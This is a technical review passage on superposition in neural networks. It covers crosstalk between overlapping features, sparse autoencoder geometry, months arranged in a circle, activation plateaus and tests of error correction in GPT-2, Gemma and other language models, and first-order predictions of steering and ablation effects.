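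Prieto and colleagues first checked the argument on 12 artificial features arranged like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a point on a circle and made features near that point likely to be present and distant ones unlikely. They then trained networks with and without a ReLU at the output, varying the number of dimensions. The linear networks projected the features onto their main directions of variation, which arranged them in a circle. In two dimensions, symmetry gives each feature a squared length of 2/12, so if the reconstruction were exact, five sixths of every readout would come from crosstalk.

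With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks learned the same circular arrangement. From six to ten dimensions, they switched to opposite pairs, since six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own axis, and the circle disappeared. Features arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere gave similar results, with the linear and ReLU networks agreeing in two or three dimensions and diverging in higher ones. However, these features are much denser than words in text, with about four of the twelve present in a typical input under the default settings.

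### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The months formed a circle in both the data and the directions of a network with 1,000 dimensions. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, as expected for directions spaced around a circle.

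A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where R² is the fraction of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. No two months had perpendicular directions. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. The other 5,405 words presumably did not reach that level with either decoder.

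These figures are weaker evidence for constructive crosstalk than they may seem. The researchers trained the linear decoder separately, so it could have cancelled the crosstalk between frequent words rather than benefited from it. The network also had enough dimensions to keep its most frequent words almost separate, since 522 is less than 800. That arrangement could still count as linear superposition, which requires only that each feature overlap with some other feature and that a linear decoder recover it well.

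Prieto and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using the network's own readouts for a word on its own and in real passages. If crosstalk were only noise, the word should be easiest to detect on its own. For "Beatles", the R² was close to zero for the word alone and above 0.5 in real passages, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of those passages. The readout for "Christmas" was 0.2 in isolation, and context again helped in 81% of passages. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context such as "barometric" helped every time.

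Related words often appear without "Beatles" and still raise its readout. The ReLU and a negative bias suppress most of these false signals. Using related words as evidence for "Beatles" lowers the average error on ordinary text, but the bias makes the network likely to miss the word in an unusual context, where no related words help raise the readout above the threshold.

Words from the same category, such as sports or proper names, formed clear clusters when the network compressed its input to 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, but weight decay restored the clusters at 800. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, also clustered by meaning. A word's position can therefore reflect its topic even when the network can barely recover whether the word is present.

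Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle of months, in a small transformer trained to report which words had already appeared in a text. This task again rewards remembering sets of related words. The experiment extends the result to another architecture but is only modest evidence about models that predict the next word.

### What sparse autoencoders do with co-active features

Costa and Tolooshams asked a similar question about SAEs. They trained four kinds of SAE on activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The four kinds differ in how they select active entries. The activations have 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 16,384 entries.

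During training, the total squared overlap between dictionary directions rose. Effective interference, which weights each overlap by how often and how strongly its two features are active together, peaked and then fell. The rise in overlap is unsurprising because the directions started out random, and random directions are already spread almost as evenly as possible. The later fall in effective interference suggests that training selectively removed overlap between features that were active together.

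When two features occur together, overlap between their directions can make a tied encoder overestimate both. Suppose the directions w₁ and w₂ have length one and are 60° apart, and the activation is w₁ + w₂. A tied encoder without a bias reads 1.5 for each feature, because each readout includes half of the other feature. The decoder then reconstructs 1.5(w₁ + w₂), which is 50% too long. If the directions were perpendicular, both readouts would be 1 and the reconstruction would be exact.

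For a pair with overlap ρ and readouts z₁ and z₂, Costa and Tolooshams show that a small training step of size η changes the overlap to approximately

ρ − 2ηρ‖z₁w₁ − z₂w₂‖².

The double bars denote the length of a vector. Unless the two features contribute identical vectors, the step moves the overlap towards zero, whether it was positive or negative. This happens only on inputs where both features are active, so it has little effect on pairs that rarely occur together. The derivation covers one input with exactly two active features, but the experiments, with about 40 active features and a standard optimiser, showed the same tendency.

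A less constrained encoder can correct the readouts without separating the write directions. In the 60° example, either adding a bias of −0.5 or shortening both encoder directions to 2/3 of their length changes both readouts from 1.5 to 1. Using separate read directions, each perpendicular to the other feature's write direction, also gives 1 and 1. The three options agree only for this input. If the activation is w₁ + 3w₂, the correct readouts are 1 and 3. The separate read directions still give these values, but the bias gives 2 and 3, and the shorter encoder directions give about 1.7 and 2.3.

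The trained SAEs behaved much as this example suggests. With tied encoders of length one and no bias, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together had overlaps near zero or slightly negative. With a bias, an adjustable encoder length or separate encoder weights, some of these pairs had clearly positive overlaps. The learned biases and lengths were close to the values that would compensate for average crosstalk. Less constrained encoders also improved reconstruction. In one family of SAEs, unexplained variance fell from 11.8% with the most constrained encoder to 8.3% with separate encoder weights.

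Overlap between active features accounted for much of the reconstruction in SAEs with separate encoder weights. The absolute values of the pairwise terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. After positive and negative terms cancelled, the net contribution was about 15–25%. Overlap generally contributed even more in published SAEs that other researchers had trained for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. These positive terms do not necessarily make any readout more accurate, unlike the constructive crosstalk in the bag-of-words network.

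All these results describe the SAE's dictionary and do not show how Pythia arranges its own features. In the controlled experiments, every SAE learned from activations of the same layer of the same model, but the overlap between co-active features depended on the choice of encoder, so at least part of the arrangement must come from the SAE. Even between repeated runs of the same kind of SAE, only 3–25% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the overall trends in overlap were stable.

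### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement between the artificial features and the words comes from how much correlated features have in common. In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, features are present or absent together, but their values can differ. For a sparse pair, about seven eighths of the variation is in the sum of the two values and one eighth is in the difference. The network needs separate directions to preserve that difference, and this is true for every pair. In the bag-of-words data, a present word always has the value 1, so two words that always occur together are indistinguishable. Thousands of words also follow a much smaller number of topics, so the covariance is closer to low rank.

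Whether a network preserves the differences between features depends on how many dimensions it has. Extra dimensions let it represent features separately even when the data has strong patterns, but some features separate at smaller network sizes than others. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their bag-of-words networks, the directions for the months became almost perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals from I to X still had an ordered arrangement. There may be no single answer for a whole network, since one group of features can be separate while another group in the same layer shares directions.

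Weight decay and the constraints on the encoder both act through the lengths of the directions. Costa and Tolooshams extended their calculation to tied SAEs whose directions can have any length. When two features are active together and have a positive overlap, with cosine ρ, a small training step is certain to reduce that cosine if their squared lengths add up to more than

2/(1 + ρ).

At 60°, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is 4/3. Two directions of length one exceed it, so training separates them. The hexagon partners have squared lengths of 2/3, which sum to exactly the limit, so each readout is already correct when the two features have equal values. If weight decay makes the directions shorter still, a training step can increase the overlap, because the readouts are too small and crosstalk helps make up the difference. The pressure towards orthogonality in the most constrained SAEs therefore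 depends partly on the requirement that every direction have length one.

Language models do not have to use tied readers, and the SAE results suggest that this removes much of the pressure to keep co-occurring features perpendicular. Most language models are also trained with weight decay and have far more features than dimensions, so at least some related features probably lie close together. The extent of this is hard to predict from the toy networks, because they are trained to reproduce every feature, whereas a language model needs only those that help it predict text.

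### Overlap that reflects a relationship

Related features may also share directions for reasons other than saving space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of overlap. Incidental interference arises when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, reuse the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. Structural interference arises when the arrangement of features represents a relationship between them, such as the order of the days of the week.

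Their main illustration places five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The triangle matches the rule that each hand beats one of the other two and loses to the other. A list of five separate directions, like the one an SAE would produce, does not show that the features belong to two groups.

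Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups from the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on the order of the features. In the example, its eigenvalue is 1.5 for every vector in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line for the coin. Features that lie entirely in spaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so they cannot interfere with each other. The method therefore finds which features can interact, even in a large matrix where the groups are not visible.

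However, the weights do not show why the features share a space. Three unrelated sparse features also form a triangle in a plane when a toy network has to compress them, and WWᵀ is the same in both cases. Co-occurrence does not distinguish these cases either. Rock and paper are mutually exclusive because a player shows only one hand at a time, but unrelated topics such as marine biology and abstract algebra also almost never occur together. Calling the overlap structural requires evidence that the arrangement follows a relationship in the data or that the network uses it in a computation.

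Prieto and colleagues provide evidence of the second kind for what they call value-coding features. These are numbers that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle, whereas a presence-coding feature represents the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the current word is "cat". Plotting items by a few value-coding features can produce a circle or a map, even if the items never occur together.

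In one experiment, a network was trained to predict which of eight compass directions led from one city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no pattern of co-occurrence to learn. The network still learned where the cities were, and a linear probe fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. A second network, which learned to add numbers modulo 113 (so that the count returns to 0 after 112), represented the numbers as sines and cosines of angles, which arranged them in circles.

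Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the representations to see which ones the networks used:

| What remained of the representation | Accuracy on compass directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions took up less than a tenth of the dimensions but were almost sufficient for both tasks. This measured downstream effect shows that the networks computed with the coordinates and angles.

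For this task the network mainly needs two numbers for each of the 1,000 cities, and two features fit easily into the available dimensions. If each city were counted as a separate feature, neighbouring cities would overlap a great deal. That overlap causes no crosstalk here, because the network receives the two cities' vectors side by side and never adds them together in one representation. Researchers therefore need to identify the right features before they can tell whether there is any superposition to explain.

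### Evidence from language models' own representations

Researchers have no list of the features in a trained language model, so the most direct evidence comes from concepts they choose in advance. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares feature directions with human ratings of meaning. It reports that related features align in ways that reflect their relationship, and argues that models do not simply keep important features perpendicular. The evidence covers a relatively small set of semantic features and concerns their geometry, not crosstalk between them.

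If such alignment is meaningful, removing it could do harm. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) acknowledges that making features less correlated reduces the side effects of changing one of them, but suggests that forcing them to be perpendicular may distort the concepts themselves. Testing this hypothesis would require checking what the model does after the features are made perpendicular.

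Text and geometry are linked more closely for the months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. In a table of co-occurrences, each month's row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the year. Apart from the constant one, the strongest are typically the sine and cosine that complete one cycle in twelve months. They give month k the coordinates cos(30°k) and sin(30°k), which place the months on a circle.

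Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry determines the geometry in word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from co-occurrence statistics. They report that their predictions also match the geometry in large language models. This supports the idea that the statistics of text shape a language model's geometry, as they did in the bag-of-words network.

However, the months do not have to occur together for this to happen. At moderate embedding dimensions, the geometry persisted even after every sentence mentioning two months was removed. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics, which for months would be the time of year. For example, December and January both often appear near words such as "snow", so their vectors can end up close even if no sentence mentions both.

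This is compatible with the low-rank argument, because a hidden variable also creates patterns between months and thousands of other words. But it means a large overlap between two related features is not evidence that they are often active together. In the altered text, "December" and "January" would still overlap, but there would be no sentences containing both words in which that overlap could distort or improve either readout.

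## Evidence of error correction in language models

The networks that Hänni and colleagues designed stop crosstalk from building up by following each layer of computation with a layer that corrects errors. Researchers look for similar correction in trained language models indirectly, by adding artificial errors to a model's activations and measuring how much of each error reaches later layers. Looking for a correcting layer directly is hard because researchers don't know the model's features well enough to check whether the features' readouts become cleaner from one layer to the next.

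### What error correction predicts

Suppose a layer stores 20,000 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, as in the earlier examples, and any readout below 0.5 has no effect on later layers. Adding a vector of length 0.5 along the direction of an absent feature brings that feature's readout to the threshold. A vector of the same length in a random direction changes a typical readout by 0.016, and the most affected of the 20,000 by about 0.06. The random vector would need a length of about 4 to bring even one absent feature to the threshold.

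A network that corrects errors should show two effects. First, small perturbations of a real activation should fade in later layers. This creates an activation plateau, a range of perturbations over which later layers hardly change. Second, perturbations along feature directions should fade less than others, because the network has to remove noise without removing the features.

### Plateaus in GPT-2 and larger models

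In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested both predictions on GPT-2 small. They gave the model ten-token passages, rotated the last token's activation in an early layer towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. There was no such plateau when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

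To test the second prediction, they needed feature directions. As a rough substitute, they used the direction from one real activation to another, although such a direction probably mixes a couple of hundred features. Perturbations in these directions changed the output sooner than perturbations towards random vectors.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so moving along it also subtracts x, which weakens every feature already present. When they instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to x, it had almost the same effect as the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. SAE directions affected the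 output more than uniformly random ones, but whether they beat the improved baseline depended on the type of SAE and on how many of its entries were active per input.

The evidence for plateaus has held up better, with some qualifications. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active SAE feature with another. In their most careful version, they also roughly preserved how much each feature overlapped with the strongest one. When they moved a real activation towards one of these, the sharpest change came after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for real targets and 52 for random ones. But the plateaus around the artificial activations were weaker than those around real ones, and about as weak as those around random vectors. A plausible-looking collection of SAE features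 is therefore not enough to produce a full plateau.

Giglemiani and colleagues also found two problems with how researchers measure plateaus. The distance between the perturbed and original activations in the last layer grew steadily from the start, with no flat region, and then rose sharply. The KL divergence, the usual measure of change in the output probabilities, stayed flat and then rose steeply even when they perturbed the activations after the final layer, when no layers remained to correct the error. Part of the flat region up to 40° may therefore come from the KL divergence itself.

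Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided the second problem by measuring distances between activations. They ran models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families on pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a series of blends of the two prompts' activations. As the blend shifted from the first prompt to the second, the final activations stayed close to those for the first, then jumped to those for the second. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final activations changed at a roughly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activations fall into stable regions, and that similar prompts often share one.

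Randomly initialised models had no such regions. The boundaries appeared during training and were sharper after more training and in larger models, so they are learned and not just a consequence of the architecture. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### The role of the MLP blocks

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which applies a layer of neurons to each position separately. Experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest that the MLP blocks produce the plateaus. Researchers blended the activations for two prompts, as before, but held the output of one kind of block fixed at its average over all the blends. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect on the plateaus, while fixing the MLP outputs removed them.

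The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. A simple explanation would be that each MLP block is slightly less sensitive near real activations than at the boundaries between regions, and that these differences multiply across layers. If each of 30 layers reduced differences inside a region by 5% relative to those at its boundary, the combined reduction would be almost 80%.

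LayerNorm, which rescales the activations entering each block, does not seem to be necessary for the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large without it had almost the same plateaus. However, that version started from a model trained with LayerNorm, and further training may have led other parts of the network to perform the same function.

These results show where the plateaus come from, but not that the MLP blocks correct crosstalk. The MLP blocks contain most of a transformer's nonlinearity apart from attention, so holding their outputs constant would probably remove a plateau whatever its purpose.

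In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error correction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They too saw the effect mainly in the MLP blocks. They traced circles through real activations and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed along each circle. The output changed slowly near real activations, but it also did so near artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, so the speed at a single activation did not distinguish the two.

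On circles through two real activations, a fast stretch between the activations usually separated two slow ones, while two artificial activations generally shared one slow stretch. A classifier based on the height of the barrier formed by the fast stretch distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones became shorter at many layers. After more layers, the artificial ones began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction. This evidence is only suggestive, because a vector can start to behave like a real activation without recovering any particular set of feature values. The correcting layer that Hänni and colleagues designed has to meet a stricter requirement, which is to return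 the same features that went in.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. A layer can cancel part of what the previous layer wrote without distinguishing features from crosstalk, so this is not direct evidence of the kind of correction the theory requires.

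### A test with pure and mixed directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) retested the second prediction with a stricter comparison in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They measured how strongly a model responds to a perturbation along a single candidate direction and to one that mixes two candidate directions. If the network recognises individual features, a perturbation split between two of them should need to be larger to have the same effect.

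Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the central experiment on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They took the last token's activation from 30 five-token prompts, rotated it after an early layer without changing its length, and measured how far the activation moved in the second-to-last layer. For an activation a and a perpendicular direction d of length one, a rotation by an angle α gives

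cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response over the 30 prompts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the maximum response along the less responsive direction.

The main candidates were contrastive directions. To find one for gender, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between at least 30 matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these directions, for 14 concepts such as tense and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, and made the two directions in each pair exactly perpendicular. A mixture is then

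d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

which is d₁ at φ = 0°, d₂ at 90°, and an even mixture at 45°.

The experiments tested two other kinds of candidate directions. The first came from MELBO, a method that searches without labelled prompts for the directions that change later activations the most. The second were the decoder directions of the 33 most active entries in a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 9B.

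Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used three kinds of control: uniformly random directions, the directions along which activations vary the most (found by PCA), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The averaged differences are the strictest control because they were built in the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept.

To summarise the results, they modelled the response to a perturbation v as

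R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …),

where the fᵢ are the directions to which the network is sensitive, the weights wᵢ say how sensitive it is to each, and F is some function of the total. The exponent p determines whether a perturbation concentrated on one direction has more effect than one spread over several. The pth root of such a sum is a weighted version of what mathematicians call an Lᵖ norm.

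If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles along the pure directions, the angle α for a mixture should satisfy

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

When p is 2, this equation describes an ellipse in the coordinates sin α cos φ and sin α sin φ. As p increases, the curve bulges outwards towards a rectangle, so mixtures need a larger perturbation. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two pure directions, so the fitted exponent depends only on how mixtures compare with the pure directions.

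For two equally sensitive directions, the equation implies that an even mixture breaks the plateau when sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the value for either direction alone. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows. In that limit, the two directions have independent thresholds.

The exponent p measures sensitivity to particular directions, which is different from flatness. A sharp step in F produces a plateau even when p is 2 and the network treats all directions alike. p can also be above 2 when the response grows steadily from the start, so the test can find sensitivity to particular directions in a model with no plateau.

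### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With p = 2, the sum inside F equals vᵀAv, where A = w₁f₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂f₂ᵀ + … is a d × d matrix. However many features contribute to A, it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues and d perpendicular axes. The value for any direction is a weighted average of the values along these axes, so the response cannot single out 20,000 feature directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

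Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show that this problem arises even without superposition. If the eigenvalues are all equal, every direction produces the same response, and if they differ, some mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a larger response than the least sensitive feature.

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, illustrate the second case. With equal weights and p = 2, the sum is 1.5 for every perturbation of length one. With p = 6, it is 1.03 along each feature and 0.84 halfway between neighbouring peaks. An exponent just above 2 would not help here because these features overlap so strongly, and at p = 4 the sum is again the same in every direction. An exponent above 2 makes it possible to favour more than d directions, but doesn't guarantee it.

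A larger exponent helps more when features overlap only slightly, because it reduces small terms much more than large ones. For 20,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions with equal weights, the sums for a perturbation of length one are approximately as follows:

| Exponent p | Sum along a feature direction | Sum along a random direction | Extra length a random perturbation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
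| 2 | 21 | 20 | 2% |
| 2.3 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 105% |

Nearly all of the response along a feature direction comes from small overlaps with the other 19,999 features when p = 2, but from the feature itself when p = 4. The remaining 2% difference at p = 2 exists because random directions are not spread perfectly evenly. If they were, both sums would be exactly 20.

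### What the test found

The fitted exponents were above 2 for all three kinds of candidate and close to 2 for the controls:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
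| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. The mean exponent for these directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the model, the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the way they measured the response. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The MELBO result is less certain because its confidence interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with those of the controls. The researchers tested SAE directions only in Gemma 2 9B.

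The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a perturbation only about 5% larger than a pure direction does, and the maximum possible difference is 41%.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a model's true features might have a larger exponent, using a small artificial network that cleans up noisy inputs in which two features are active. The network has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features, and its feature directions are known. Along the true directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the values in language models. The contrastive directions are probably also imperfect, so their exponents may be lower than those of the true features.

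This network is better evidence for the method than for what language models do. Its weights are random, apart from two overall scaling factors, and it suppresses small inputs by design because its neurons apply tanh³, which is very flat near zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they do not rely much on the network's exact exponents.

Another reason the measured exponent may be too low is that fitting a pair of directions ignores every other feature. The others are nearly perpendicular to both directions, but thousands of small overlaps can add up. In the example with 20,000 features and a true exponent of 3, the other features contribute about 1.0 to the sum in every direction, as much as the feature itself. Comparing pure directions with even mixtures would then give a fitted exponent of about 2.4. This calculation assumes random directions with equal weights, so it shows only that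 a measured exponent near 2.3 is compatible with a considerably larger true one.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the largest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Whether the results require superposition

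A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that the GPT-2 results would hold for any network that behaves correctly and reads information along particular directions, even if none of its features overlap. Similar inputs usually require similar outputs, so a well-trained network should tolerate small changes around real activations, but it need not do so around vectors that never occur. A random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to any given read direction and so changes the readout very little, while a perturbation along that direction changes it a lot.

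Heimersheim replied that this explains why a network should be stable but not what makes it stable. He still thought some kind of error correction was needed to explain the results, but agreed that it need not be the kind that computation in superposition requires.

The 2026 test addresses part of the objection. If later layers only took linear readouts along particular directions, the squared distance between the perturbed and original activations would be a quadratic function of the perturbation, so the exponent would be exactly 2, however sensitive some directions were. An exponent above 2 requires a nonlinearity that responds differently to some directions than to mixtures of them. The result is also unlikely to come only from how activations are spread out, because the random differences have the same covariance and still gave an exponent close to 2.

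However, a network without superposition could also pass the test. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each has a neuron that responds only when the feature's readout exceeds 1. A perturbation along either direction must be longer than 1 to have an effect, while an equal mixture of the two must be longer than about 1.41. This gives the largest possible exponent even though the features don't overlap.

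The argument about eigenvalues would support superposition only if the network favoured more directions than it has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so all 33 could in principle be perpendicular to one another. The exponent is therefore evidence that the network is sensitive to particular directions. Error correction in superposition requires this sensitivity, but other mechanisms could produce it.

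Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction. They also suggest that real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that later layers push small deviations back towards it. Those layers would then correct errors without detecting features as fixed directions.

Li and colleagues point out that a layer much narrower than the number of features could work by several mechanisms, so we can't conclude from its width alone that it computes in superposition.

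### Artificial perturbations and natural crosstalk

Even if later layers remove small perturbations, they may not remove crosstalk. These experiments add a vector to an activation, whereas crosstalk on ordinary text comes from features that are supposed to be there. In the earlier example of an English contract, "legal document" has the value 3 and creates a false readout of 0.6 for French. To correct this, the network has to remove the 0.6 while leaving "legal document" at 3. Pushing the whole activation back towards a typical one might not do either.

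The experiments also measure how far the perturbed activation ends up from the unperturbed one, which already includes any crosstalk. If the false French readout changes the model's output on the contract, the measured response to a perturbation of size zero is still zero. The plateau around an activation could therefore be wide even if crosstalk in that activation has already caused a mistake.

A strong response along a feature direction can include both signal and crosstalk. Adding more of the "legal document" feature should change later layers, because the model should treat the text as more legal. If the addition also raises the false readout for French, that changes later layers too. The distance in the second-to-last layer combines both effects, so it cannot be used to determine how much of the crosstalk the network removed.

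Natural crosstalk is also more predictable than a random perturbation. It recurs whenever the same features are active together, so training can reduce it by adjusting the read directions for those features, without creating a plateau. Some crosstalk may help, as it did for "Christmas" and "Beatles" in the bag-of-words network. So a model could handle its usual crosstalk well and still be sensitive to an artificial perturbation of the same size.

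A more direct experiment would track false readouts through the layers. Researchers would find ordinary inputs where a feature is absent but crosstalk from another feature makes it appear weakly present. They would compare these with inputs where the feature is weakly present and has the same initial readout. If the network corrects crosstalk, the false readout should fade in later layers while the true one persists. This experiment would need reliable feature directions in several layers and an independent way to tell whether the feature is present. The perturbation experiments need neither, so they are much easier to run, but they don't show whether the network corrects crosstalk that occurs naturally.

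## Whether overlap predicts the effects of steering and ablation

The perturbation experiments measured how far a whole activation vector moved in later layers, while steering and ablation can show what happens to individual features. Steering adds a feature's write direction to the activations, and ablation subtracts it. If overlap affects computation, changing one feature should also change the features whose directions overlap with its own, with larger changes for larger overlaps.

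The evidence suggests that overlap only partly predicts the effects of steering and ablation. In the largest test of feature pairs described below, features with closely aligned write directions usually affected each other, but most of the strong effects were between features whose write directions had lower cosine similarity.

### The first-order prediction

Let φⱼ(h) be the value of feature j in a later layer, as a function of the activation vector h in an earlier one. Steering along feature i with strength α replaces h with h + αwᵢ. For a small α, feature j changes by approximately

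φⱼ(h + αwᵢ) − φⱼ(h) ≈ α∇φⱼ(h)·wᵢ.

Each of the d entries of the gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the rate at which feature j changes with one coordinate of h. Ablation is the case α = −fᵢ, because removing a feature with value fᵢ subtracts fᵢwᵢ. Ablating an absent feature (fᵢ = 0) therefore changes nothing, even if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

The dot product in this formula measures how much feature i's write direction overlaps with the direction to which feature j is sensitive on this input. For directions of length one, it equals the cosine between the two features' write directions only if feature j reads and writes along the same direction, the layers in between leave the signal unchanged, and feature j is already above its threshold. Below the threshold, a ReLU has a gradient of zero.

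A single neuron between the two layers is enough to separate the two quantities. Suppose that the neuron has the read direction v and adds its output along the direction u, and that a later component reads feature j with rⱼ. While the neuron and feature j are both active, the rate of change is

∇φⱼ(h)·wᵢ = rⱼ·wᵢ + (rⱼ·u)(v·wᵢ).

The first term is the direct path through the residual stream, and the second is the path through the neuron. With rⱼ·wᵢ = 0.1, rⱼ·u = 0.5 and v·wᵢ = 0.8, the total is 0.5 on an input where the neuron is active and 0.1 on one where it is inactive. The write directions are the same in both cases, so their cosine cannot predict both effects.

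The approximation also fails for large changes. In the earlier example, "legal document" has an overlap of 0.2 with the readout for French, which has a threshold of 1. On a text with neither feature, steering along "legal document" at strength 3 raises that readout only to 0.6, so it has no further effect. At strength 6, the readout reaches 1.2 and the neuron responds. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so the formula predicts no effect at any strength. Activation plateaus cause the same problem, because the gradient inside a plateau underestimates the effect of a perturbation large enough to leave it.

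### How accurate the derivative is

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested the first-order prediction between adjacent layers. The main test used two SAEs, at layers 3 and 4 of the small language model Pythia-70M. Each had 32,768 entries and kept the 16 largest values. Li ablated one active entry at layer 3 and compared the actual changes in the layer-4 values with those predicted from the derivatives. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change.

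The standard prediction uses derivatives and assumes that the same 16 entries stay active. Its median error was 0.739. Li then added the predicted changes to the readouts of all 32,768 entries and selected the 16 largest again, which reduced the error to 0.121. So the derivatives predicted the readouts fairly well, and most of the error came from assuming that the selection stayed the same. When a small change lifts an entry above the cutoff, its value jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. Across five pairs of SAEs that select entries this way, ablating one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

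In a pair of SAEs with ReLUs, where values grow continuously from zero, the standard prediction had an error of only 0.075. Errors were also low when Li reduced a feature in the main pair by 10% instead of removing it, at below 0.02 for both predictions. But when Li ablated all 16 active features at once, the errors were 0.63 for the standard prediction and 0.67 with reselection, not much better than predicting no change.

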